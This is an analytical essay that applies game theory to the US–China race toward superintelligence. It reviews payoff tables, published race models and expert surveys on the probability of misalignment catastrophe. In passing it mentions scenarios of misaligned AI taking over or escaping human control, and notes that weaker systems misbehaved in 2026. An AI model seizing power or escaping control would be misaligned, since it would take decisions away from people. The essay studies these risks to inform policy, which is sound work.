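So far, the tables have set A's choices against its rival's possible choices. In conversations about AI, people often set A's choices against the possible results instead, without noticing. An official whose rival has paused might say, "Either this technology will destroy us or it won't. If it will, it makes no difference whether we raced. If it won't, we would rather have won. So we should race." This table shows the official's reasoning, using the values from before.

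| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 1 | −1 |
| **A pauses** | 0.6 | −1 |

Racing weakly dominates here, and because *q* isn't in the table, the official's argument would be the same if *q* were 99%. The argument is wrong because it compares the outcomes within each column and ignores that A's choice affects which column comes true. If B pauses, nobody except A would be building a superintelligence, so the probability of the right-hand column is *q* if A races and zero if A pauses.

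The philosopher Richard Jeffrey explained this mistake in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section headed "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example is nuclear disarmament. Suppose a country must either arm or disarm, and its rival will follow its lead. War is less terrible without nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them, partly because nobody has to worry about accidents. Here are some possible values:

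| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both war and peace, so it strictly dominates arming. But people who believe in deterrence think that arming makes war much less likely. Suppose they put the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming then has an average value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. On these estimates they should arm, even though disarming dominates.

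*Commonplaces and Comments 5* quotes Jeffrey, who says that dominance reasoning also requires the conditions to be equally likely whichever act one performs. A supporter of disarmament can meet this requirement by arguing that nuclear weapons make accidental war more likely by as much as they make deliberate war less likely. The two sides should therefore argue about what causes war, which is a factual question.

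His general remedy is to drop the shortcut and calculate each act's average value using the probabilities that hold if one performs that act. For the official's table, this gives 1 − 2*q* for racing and 0.6 for pausing, so the threshold is again 20%.

Comparing A's choices against each choice its rival might make can lead to the same mistake. At *q* = 0.1, racing strictly dominates, so A should race if its choice doesn't affect B's. Suppose, though, that B is watching and will race if A does, but may pause if A pauses. Racing then gives A 0.35. If the chance that B follows A into a pause is *y*, pausing gives A 0.6*y* − 0.1(1 − *y*), which is more than 0.35 once *y* is above about 64%. In that case A should pause, even though the payoffs are those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and racing is the better reply to either choice by B. The issue doesn't arise in the standard game, where neither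 side sees the other's choice before making its own, but governments can watch each other for years.

A's choice might also be linked to B's without influencing it. If American and Chinese officials read the same research and reason in the same way, an American decision to pause would be good evidence that China is about to pause too, even if Beijing never heard about it. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act. In a later essay, *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses a parallel case based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to get cancer. If Fisher was right, quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacked the gene, but it would not protect anyone's health. Such puzzles led many philosophers to conclude that only an act's effects should count. Jeffrey instead questioned whether such cases involve genuine decisions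 at all. A government can avoid the dispute by counting only the influence it could have, for example by announcing its pause and letting foreign inspectors check it.

### Papenhausen's case against the prisoner's dilemma

In August 2026 the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen published *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which works out the threshold for general readers. When students first grasp the danger of superintelligence, they tend to ask why anyone is still building it, and the usual answer is that it's an arms race. Papenhausen quotes two people who give that answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break out and race ahead. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons without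 using them, while making a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless P(doom), the informal name for *q*, is "well north of 50%".

Papenhausen replies that nuclear weapons involve two different games. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's example, a country loses 1 by building but can then take 2 from an unarmed opponent. If both build, each loses 1 and the result is a standoff. Using the weapons is a trust dilemma if each side can retaliate and a first strike would weaken the retaliation without preventing it. A country loses nothing if there is peace, 2 if it strikes first, 4 if both strike, and 5 if it holds back while the other strikes. So each side prefers peace but would strike if it expected the other to. According to Papenhausen, the race to superintelligence is more like using the weapons than building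 them.

The post's model assigns a mutual pause a value of 0. Losing is as bad as winning is good, catastrophe is worse than losing, and if both countries race, they are equally likely to win. The threshold is the same as in the rule derived above: the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. In the earlier table, winning is 0.4 better than a mutual pause and catastrophe is 1.6 worse, so the threshold is 0.4 / 2.0, or 20%.

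If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Papenhausen finds 99 plausible and calls nine a fairly conservative assumption, because catastrophe would mean that humans completely lose control over the future and probably go extinct. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model and reach a similar conclusion, that pausing serves each state's own interest once losing control would be bad enough.

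Papenhausen seems right that Ash's figure of 50% is higher than two countries would need to keep an agreement to pause, since a modest risk of misalignment can make a joint pause stable. But Ash was also worried about a rival that builds in secret and succeeds. For a country facing that rival, 50% is too low to justify pausing, and even an enormous risk may not be enough, because in Papenhausen's model too, racing is the better reply to a racer at any *q* below 1.

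The post calls an agreement feasible only in the sense that neither side would want to break it if it were sure the other would keep it, and says the hard part is verification and assurance. How sure each side must be depends on the payoffs, including the payoff from losing. Papenhausen is therefore correct that the fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear could still stop two countries from trusting each other enough to pause.

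A footnote compares the problem to the making of the atomic bomb, when some people feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated before the first test that the probability was small. If it had been high enough, the wartime powers would have been in a trust dilemma over whether to build the bomb. The comparison fits the structure of the game, but nobody has a way to calculate the probability of misalignment comparable to the one the physicists had for their *q*.

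### Objections from the post's readers

One reader questioned the payoffs, pointing out that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad for someone who cares about using the whole universe's resources according to their own values. The reader at first dismissed this because real decision-makers don't do that kind of arithmetic, but then thought of a more ordinary reason. For an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that made the gain from winning three times the loss from catastrophe, the threshold would be 75%. Papenhausen doubted that most government officials consider life extension but thought the heads of AI companies very well might. The reader expected officials to start thinking about both extinction and life extension at about the same time, when they began to take superintelligence seriously.

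The same reader also thought that losing might not be so bad, because the winners probably wouldn't wipe out the losers and would share many of their values. How bad losing is has no effect on the threshold, as Papenhausen replied, but it can change the game when the risk of misalignment is very low. If, compared with a mutual pause, a country would gain more by winning than it would give up by losing, both countries may prefer a race to a pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it gives neither country a reason to negotiate a pause. In the earlier table, it would happen if a mutual pause were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6 and *q* were below about 7%.

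Another reader asked about "Doomsday", a game in which everyone suffers a huge loss unless both sides hold back, as in Tegmark's table. Papenhausen had expected this game to play a bigger part in the post, but found that it occurs only when P(doom) is exactly 1. For anyone who accepts even a 1% chance that the winner keeps control, the game is no longer Doomsday, and pausing is no longer even weakly dominant.

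The model assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat later ones or prevent anyone from building them. But Papenhausen noted that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause catastrophe, pausing could be the best choice across a range of high probabilities. Adapting the earlier table shows how large that range might be. Suppose that each racer's system has an independent chance *q* of being misaligned and that either one could destroy everything. With one racer, the risk is *q*. With two, both systems have to be safe, so the risk rises to 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is 51% if *q* is 30% and 75% if *q* is 50%. Joining a rival's race therefore makes catastrophe more likely. With the same payoffs as before, pausing is the better reply to a racing rival once *q* is above one third. It is already the better reply to a pausing rival above 20%, so pausing strictly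 dominates racing when *q* is above one third.

This version is much more favourable to Tegmark's argument than the others, but whether it is realistic depends on how quickly the first superintelligence could shut down its competitors. If it could do so within days, the second system might never exist. If the two arrived close together, or the leader was reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, there might be two separate chances of disaster. People who expect superintelligence to be the most powerful therefore have the least reason to think this version is realistic, because they tend to think the first system would decide the outcome.

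Papenhausen also argues that most of the people with authority over the race take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible, and points out that some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more. But in a game between countries, the outcome depends on the governments' credences, which may differ from each other. Suppose that A puts *q* at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.1, with the payoffs in the first table, and that each knows the other's view. B will race whatever A does. A would keep a mutual pause but knows that B won't, so it races too, for an average payoff of 0.05 instead of −0.3. Making A more worried wouldn't help, because A would race against a racing rival even if it put *q* at 0.9. Raising B's estimate from 0.1 to 0.25 would help, because each country would then be willing to pause if the other did.

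## Game-theoretic models of a race that can ruin everyone

In most of the tables above, a superintelligence built in a race is equally likely to cause catastrophe however fast each side goes. Since 2013 researchers have published more detailed models, and in some of them the danger grows as the racers speed up. The models' conclusions seem to conflict. Some show that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest, while others show that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a country that holds back can still win and whether its restraint makes anyone safer.

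### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

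A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, from 0 (the teams do not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that every team knows every other team's ability. Call the leader's safety level *s* and its lead in ability over the runner-up Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so its payoff from winning would be about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It will therefore stay behind as long as

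*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the runner-up pass, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would then get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake. If the enmity were 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution and still win. But if two teams are exactly level, even slight enmity drives safety to zero, since each can win by being a little more reckless than the other.

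In this model, a worse disaster makes the race safer because it lowers enmity. Enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, enmity is only 0.1. A lead of 0.1 is then enough to make the race completely safe, because the runner-up fears disaster too much to gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and some upper limit. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the limit is 1:

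| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and so do extra teams in most cases. Extra teams can lower the risk when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is able enough to be careful.

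Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to drop precautions to stay ahead. This counts against the United States and China telling each other more about their progress, though the paper also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

The risk depends heavily on how much speed a team can gain by skimping on safety. If the upper limit on ability is 4 instead of 1, ability usually decides the race, and the chance of disaster for two bitter enemies with full information falls from 67% to 23%.

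The model assumes the haste claim. In it, danger comes only from skipped precautions, so a team that takes enough precautions faces no risk. It also assumes that no team can decline to build, so one always finishes. The model therefore explains how competition could make AI more dangerous, but a country can't use it to decide whether to stop.

### When the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do allow states to stop racing. They start from the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They defend neither assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect the race itself to be extremely dangerous.

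One danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and there would be less reason to hurry. The United States could try to hide the project, but one that large is hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Spying does not solve the problem either, because if China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

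The argument about losing control is similar. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to copy it or intervene, which would leave engineers little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled system could concentrate power dangerously within the country that built it.

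This argument is a good reply to people who are very confident that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage but worry little about controlling it. It shows that the two judgements are linked, but not how large the risk is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their printed table fits their description only if one reads the column player's payoff first, which is the reverse of the usual order. Read the usual way, it would make cooperation better whatever the other state did, and there would be no dilemma. With A's payoff first, the game they describe is this:

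| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is A's probability that B will pause, pausing gives A an average of 10*p* and racing gives it 1 + *p*. A should pause if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue that inspectors could be far from perfect, because a mutual pause is so much better than a mutual race.

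The threshold is also low because a lone pause is worth 0 in the table, only slightly worse than a mutual race. That is odd if states regard falling under a rival's power as one of the worst possible outcomes. If a lone pause were worth −20, A would need to be about 72% sure that B would pause too.

Katzke and Futerman's own counter-example suggests an even higher bar. They were replying to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, who argued that a state that cares about survival must also care about human extinction, since no state can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman agree, but point out that the state may face a likelier threat. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad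 as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the United States would stop if it could trust China to stop. But in this example, where the United States has a 10% risk of losing control, that takes a great deal of trust, because stopping is better only if it is more than 90% sure that China will stop too. Greater danger does make trust easier, as they say. If the risk were 40%, the threshold would fall to 60%.

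Their claim that both states would prefer a joint pause also assumes that states seek only security. Such a state would value victory no more than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, so any appreciable risk is a reason to prefer the pause. A government that wanted to dominate others, or that expected superintelligence to cure most diseases, would accept some risk for those gains.

### Changing the payoffs one at a time

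In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then revise it as they add arguments. Each column below shows one country's payoffs at a stage of the argument.

| | The case for racing | Greater dangers | Doubts about dominance | Gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
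| **It races alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **It holds back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. They list five ways AI might cause a disaster: a takeover by misaligned systems, misuse of obedient ones, a preventive war, a series of shocks that makes society collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the takeover. Reducing the other dangers would require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time that a race does not allow.

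They also argue that racing undermines safety research itself. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use if nobody can stop development when the result is bad.

These are serious reasons to expect a mutual race to go badly, but lowering its payoff to 1 doesn't change anybody's choice. The payoffs now match the first prisoner's dilemma above, so racing still strictly dominates.

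The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because theft, sabotage and slow manufacturing could stop the winner from dominating anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is now no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race.

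The game becomes a trust dilemma only when the payoff from mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one third. The authors justify the increase by arguing that cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers they have described, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. Those benefits may be real, but they depend on the two countries cooperating, which supporters of racing doubt will happen. The authors warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but this increase changes the order of the payoffs, which determines what kind of game it is.

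The same result follows more directly from the harm that a lone racer could do to both countries by losing control. The paper's model leaves this harm out, because it lowers only the payoff from a mutual race. If we start from the first column and subtract 2 from every outcome in which somebody races, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race 0, and holding back alone −2. Neither country then wants to race if the other holds back, even though the payoff from mutual restraint is still only 3. Misalignment alone can therefore produce a trust dilemma if the expected harm is large enough, even for someone who is sceptical about the benefits of cooperation.

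In all four columns, a country does better to race if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's racing may provoke the other. In a footnote, they add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this consideration aside.

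The same two philosophers and the political scientist Matthew Rendall later made the case without a payoff table. Rendall and colleagues give more space to war and worry, for example, that a nuclear power falling behind might hand its launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

### A pause that can still win

Dung and Aguirre are also among the authors of the paper by Roussel and colleagues, which contains the fullest model of a moratorium. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

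- *s* is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racer wins, it therefore has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers.
- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the gap decides who wins.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
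- *C* is the cost of catastrophe, compared with a safe win worth 1.

A state's average payoff, if its own safety level is *s*₁ and its rival's is *s*₂, is

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*].

The winner's safety level determines the risk for both states. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This probability is one half when the gap Δ is zero. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by *e*^((1 − *s*)/σ).

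Between two equal rivals with *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, racing multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, so a racer beats a pauser 82% of the time. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. So if B pauses, A does better by pausing too when *C* is above about 1.6.

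If A and B both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. A's payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If A pauses while B races, A still wins 18% of the time, and its payoff is 0.182 − 0.123*C*. Pausing is better for A only when *C* is above about 8.9.

The general formulas are similar. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ. A state should pause against a pauser if

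*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *r* − 1,

and against a racer if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *r* − 1.

These thresholds define four "worlds". If the harm from catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, equal rivals are in Preemption, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in Trust, where each wants to do what the other does. Above 8.9 times, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

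The remaining world, Subversion, requires a frontrunner with a clear lead. If the gap is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard races against a pausing frontrunner until *C* reaches about 3.6. When *C* is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard accepts the danger because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it would probably lose otherwise. So pausing can be in one country's own interest without giving its rival a reason to pause too.

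Changing one number at a time for equal rivals gives these thresholds for *C*:

| | Pause against a pauser | Pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, σ = 0.1, *s* = 0.85** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| ***W* = 0.7** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| ***s* = 0.5** | about 0 | 73 |

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive, and so does greater uncertainty, σ. This parameter measures how much luck affects who wins, and when luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formula one of the states always wins.

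In this model, pausing can be the best reply to a racer. In the simpler algebra above, the severity of catastrophe cancelled out when the rival was certain to finish, because one country's pause did nothing to prevent the disaster. Here it doesn't cancel, because a state that "pauses" can still win, and the superintelligence it then builds is perfectly safe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%, which is the only reason to pause against a racer. A country that really stopped work would have no chance of winning, so the risk would stay at 15% and no value of *C* would make stopping worthwhile.

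The model therefore describes a slow and careful project better than a moratorium, because even when both states pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence and the other loses to it. The assumption that enough care removes all the risk repeats the haste claim, and someone who thinks nobody can yet align a superintelligence at any speed would reject it.

The 73 in the table comes from another assumption, that racers who take more risk are also faster. Lowering *s* to 0.5 raises the risk of catastrophe in a race to 50%, which makes pausing more attractive if the other side pauses. But it also makes a reckless racer faster, so a pauser's chance of beating it drops from 18% to less than 1%. Pausing against a racer then hardly reduces the danger, and catastrophe would have to be about 73 times as bad as a safe win is good to justify pausing. If the risk rose to 50% without making the racer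 any faster, the threshold would fall to about 0.7. The model ties risk to speed by a fixed formula, but nobody knows how closely the two are related.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the cost of losing control as rising, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people think. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but we can't tell from them whether a government's *C* is nearer to 1 or to 10. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

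### The prisoner's dilemma from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions, while under others cooperation can be stable. In their model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country will build AGI. The winner gains more, but the loser also benefits by adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c* when AGI arrives, which represents the risks of misalignment, misuse and war.

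If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (winner's prize − loser's prize) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2 and *x* is 25%. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, so it gains 25% of the difference between the prizes, which is 2. If the shared cost is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, the game is what the paper calls a coordination game, which here means the same as a trust dilemma. The table gives one country's payoffs for a shared cost below 2 and for one above 2.

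| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **It accelerates alone** | 7 | 5 |
| **Both stay at baseline** | 6 | 6 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |
| **It stays at baseline alone** | 3 | 1 |

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better by 2 if it accelerates too. This would be true even if *c* were 1,000, because both countries bear the full loss as soon as one accelerates, and the other can't avoid any of it by being careful.

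This explains most of the difference from the moratorium paper. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on who wins, so a careful country has some chance of preventing catastrophe by finishing first. For Abraham and colleagues, a careful winner suffers the same loss as a reckless one if its rival accelerated. Neither assumption is obviously right. If the leader's own system is the main threat, a careful leader should make the world safer, but if the danger comes from the tension of the race or from a misaligned system that arrives second, the leader's care may make little difference.

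Abraham and colleagues accept that the danger might be greater when both countries accelerate than when only one does. In the example, staying at baseline would be the better reply to an accelerating rival if the second country to accelerate added more than 2 to the shared loss. With *c* at 3, staying at baseline would then be better whatever the rival did.

The report's model has no option to pause. AGI arrives whichever pace the countries choose, and at the baseline pace it arrives without the shared cost, *c*. This makes the model a poor test of the claim that the technology itself is uncontrollable. If a careful project were just as likely to end in catastrophe, *c* would apply to both choices and give neither country a reason to slow down.

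*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation might appear once the model includes risks to everyone that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Here too, the shared danger gives the rivals a reason to cooperate only if it outweighs what each hopes to gain.

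### Models in which the race takes time

Because governments make decisions repeatedly, Abraham and colleagues also describe a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have.

In the example with *c* at 1, accelerating against a cautious rival was worth 7 instead of 6. Suppose countries must stick to one pace throughout and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. A country will stay at baseline alongside its rival if that earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it needs an extra 1 per round, and at 90% it needs an extra 9. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, when it would matter most. It is also unclear why a slower country would earn more from ordinary AI, unless acceleration diverted money from useful products or led to accidents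 that put customers off.

The threat of punishment can help countries cooperate. Both could stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can work if AGI is far enough away and ordinary returns are higher when both stay at baseline than when both accelerate. But the other country has to notice the cheating and respond before AGI arrives, so a country that cheats shortly before then may never be punished.

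Other recent models let the racers slow down and speed up again. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this idea with two firms that can set their speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at its own steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm. In one pattern of behaviour, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied, both pause when they are not too far beyond what is safe, and both race when they are further beyond it.

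A leader that behaves like this uses its lead for safety, much as in the 2013 model, but it doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the lead to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies a similar choice. In one simulated case, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months, the longest it can before its rival overtakes it, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for those twelve months and work on safety, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%.

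A joint pause can last longer than one country's pause, because neither country has to worry about the other passing it. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7% if the first superintelligence determines the outcome, but leaves it at 79% if the follower's system continues to develop regardless.

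## How likely misalignment is, and who thinks so

The game two countries are playing depends on *q*, the probability that a superintelligence built in a race causes catastrophe. Nobody can measure *q* without building one, but researchers have given their opinions in surveys and interviews. The misbehaviour of much weaker systems in 2026 provides some evidence that is more direct.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

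In October 2023 Grace's research group, AI Impacts, wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published two years later by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports four sets of answers that bear on *q*. Almost everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person also got one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

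| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment** | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| **Inability to control advanced AI causes it** | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| **AI advances cause it within 100 years** | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| **The machines, once built, have "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction** | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

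The question about control comes closest to *q*, because it leaves out disasters that people cause by misusing an obedient system. Its median answer was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. That is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI and can't be more likely than all kinds together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency suggests that the figures are not very reliable.

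A government deciding whether to race would need to know how likely catastrophe is if somebody builds a superintelligence. The extinction questions also cover futures in which nobody ever does, and none of the four questions mentions a race. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a disastrous loss of control at 10%, but thinks it could happen only with a superintelligence and that there is a 50% chance of anyone building one. That researcher's probability of catastrophe if somebody does build one is 20%, and it would be higher if they thought racing made builders careless. However, the question about long-run effects does assume that the machines exist, and its median was only 5%.

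The researchers' mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures, and close to the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume. The paper compares the researchers with an audience at Harvard. The audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%, but people who choose to attend an event on the subject are not typical.

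Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

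This makes the survey a fair picture of what researchers would say, but it doesn't show that they are right. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the organisers' framing of the questions encourages alarming answers. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues also accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents answered in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

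### Other surveys

Professional forecasters are much less worried. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts in the same study. These figures exclude disasters after 2100 and futures in which people survive under a machine's control, which also count as catastrophes here. Those exclusions would explain some of the gap with the AI Impacts survey, but probably not all of it.

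A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest they are not. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts. The results may not conflict with the 2023 survey, since a person who puts the risk at 5% could sensibly say that other things concern them more. Even in that survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet when given a standard description of the alignment problem, 54% rated the problem as very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.

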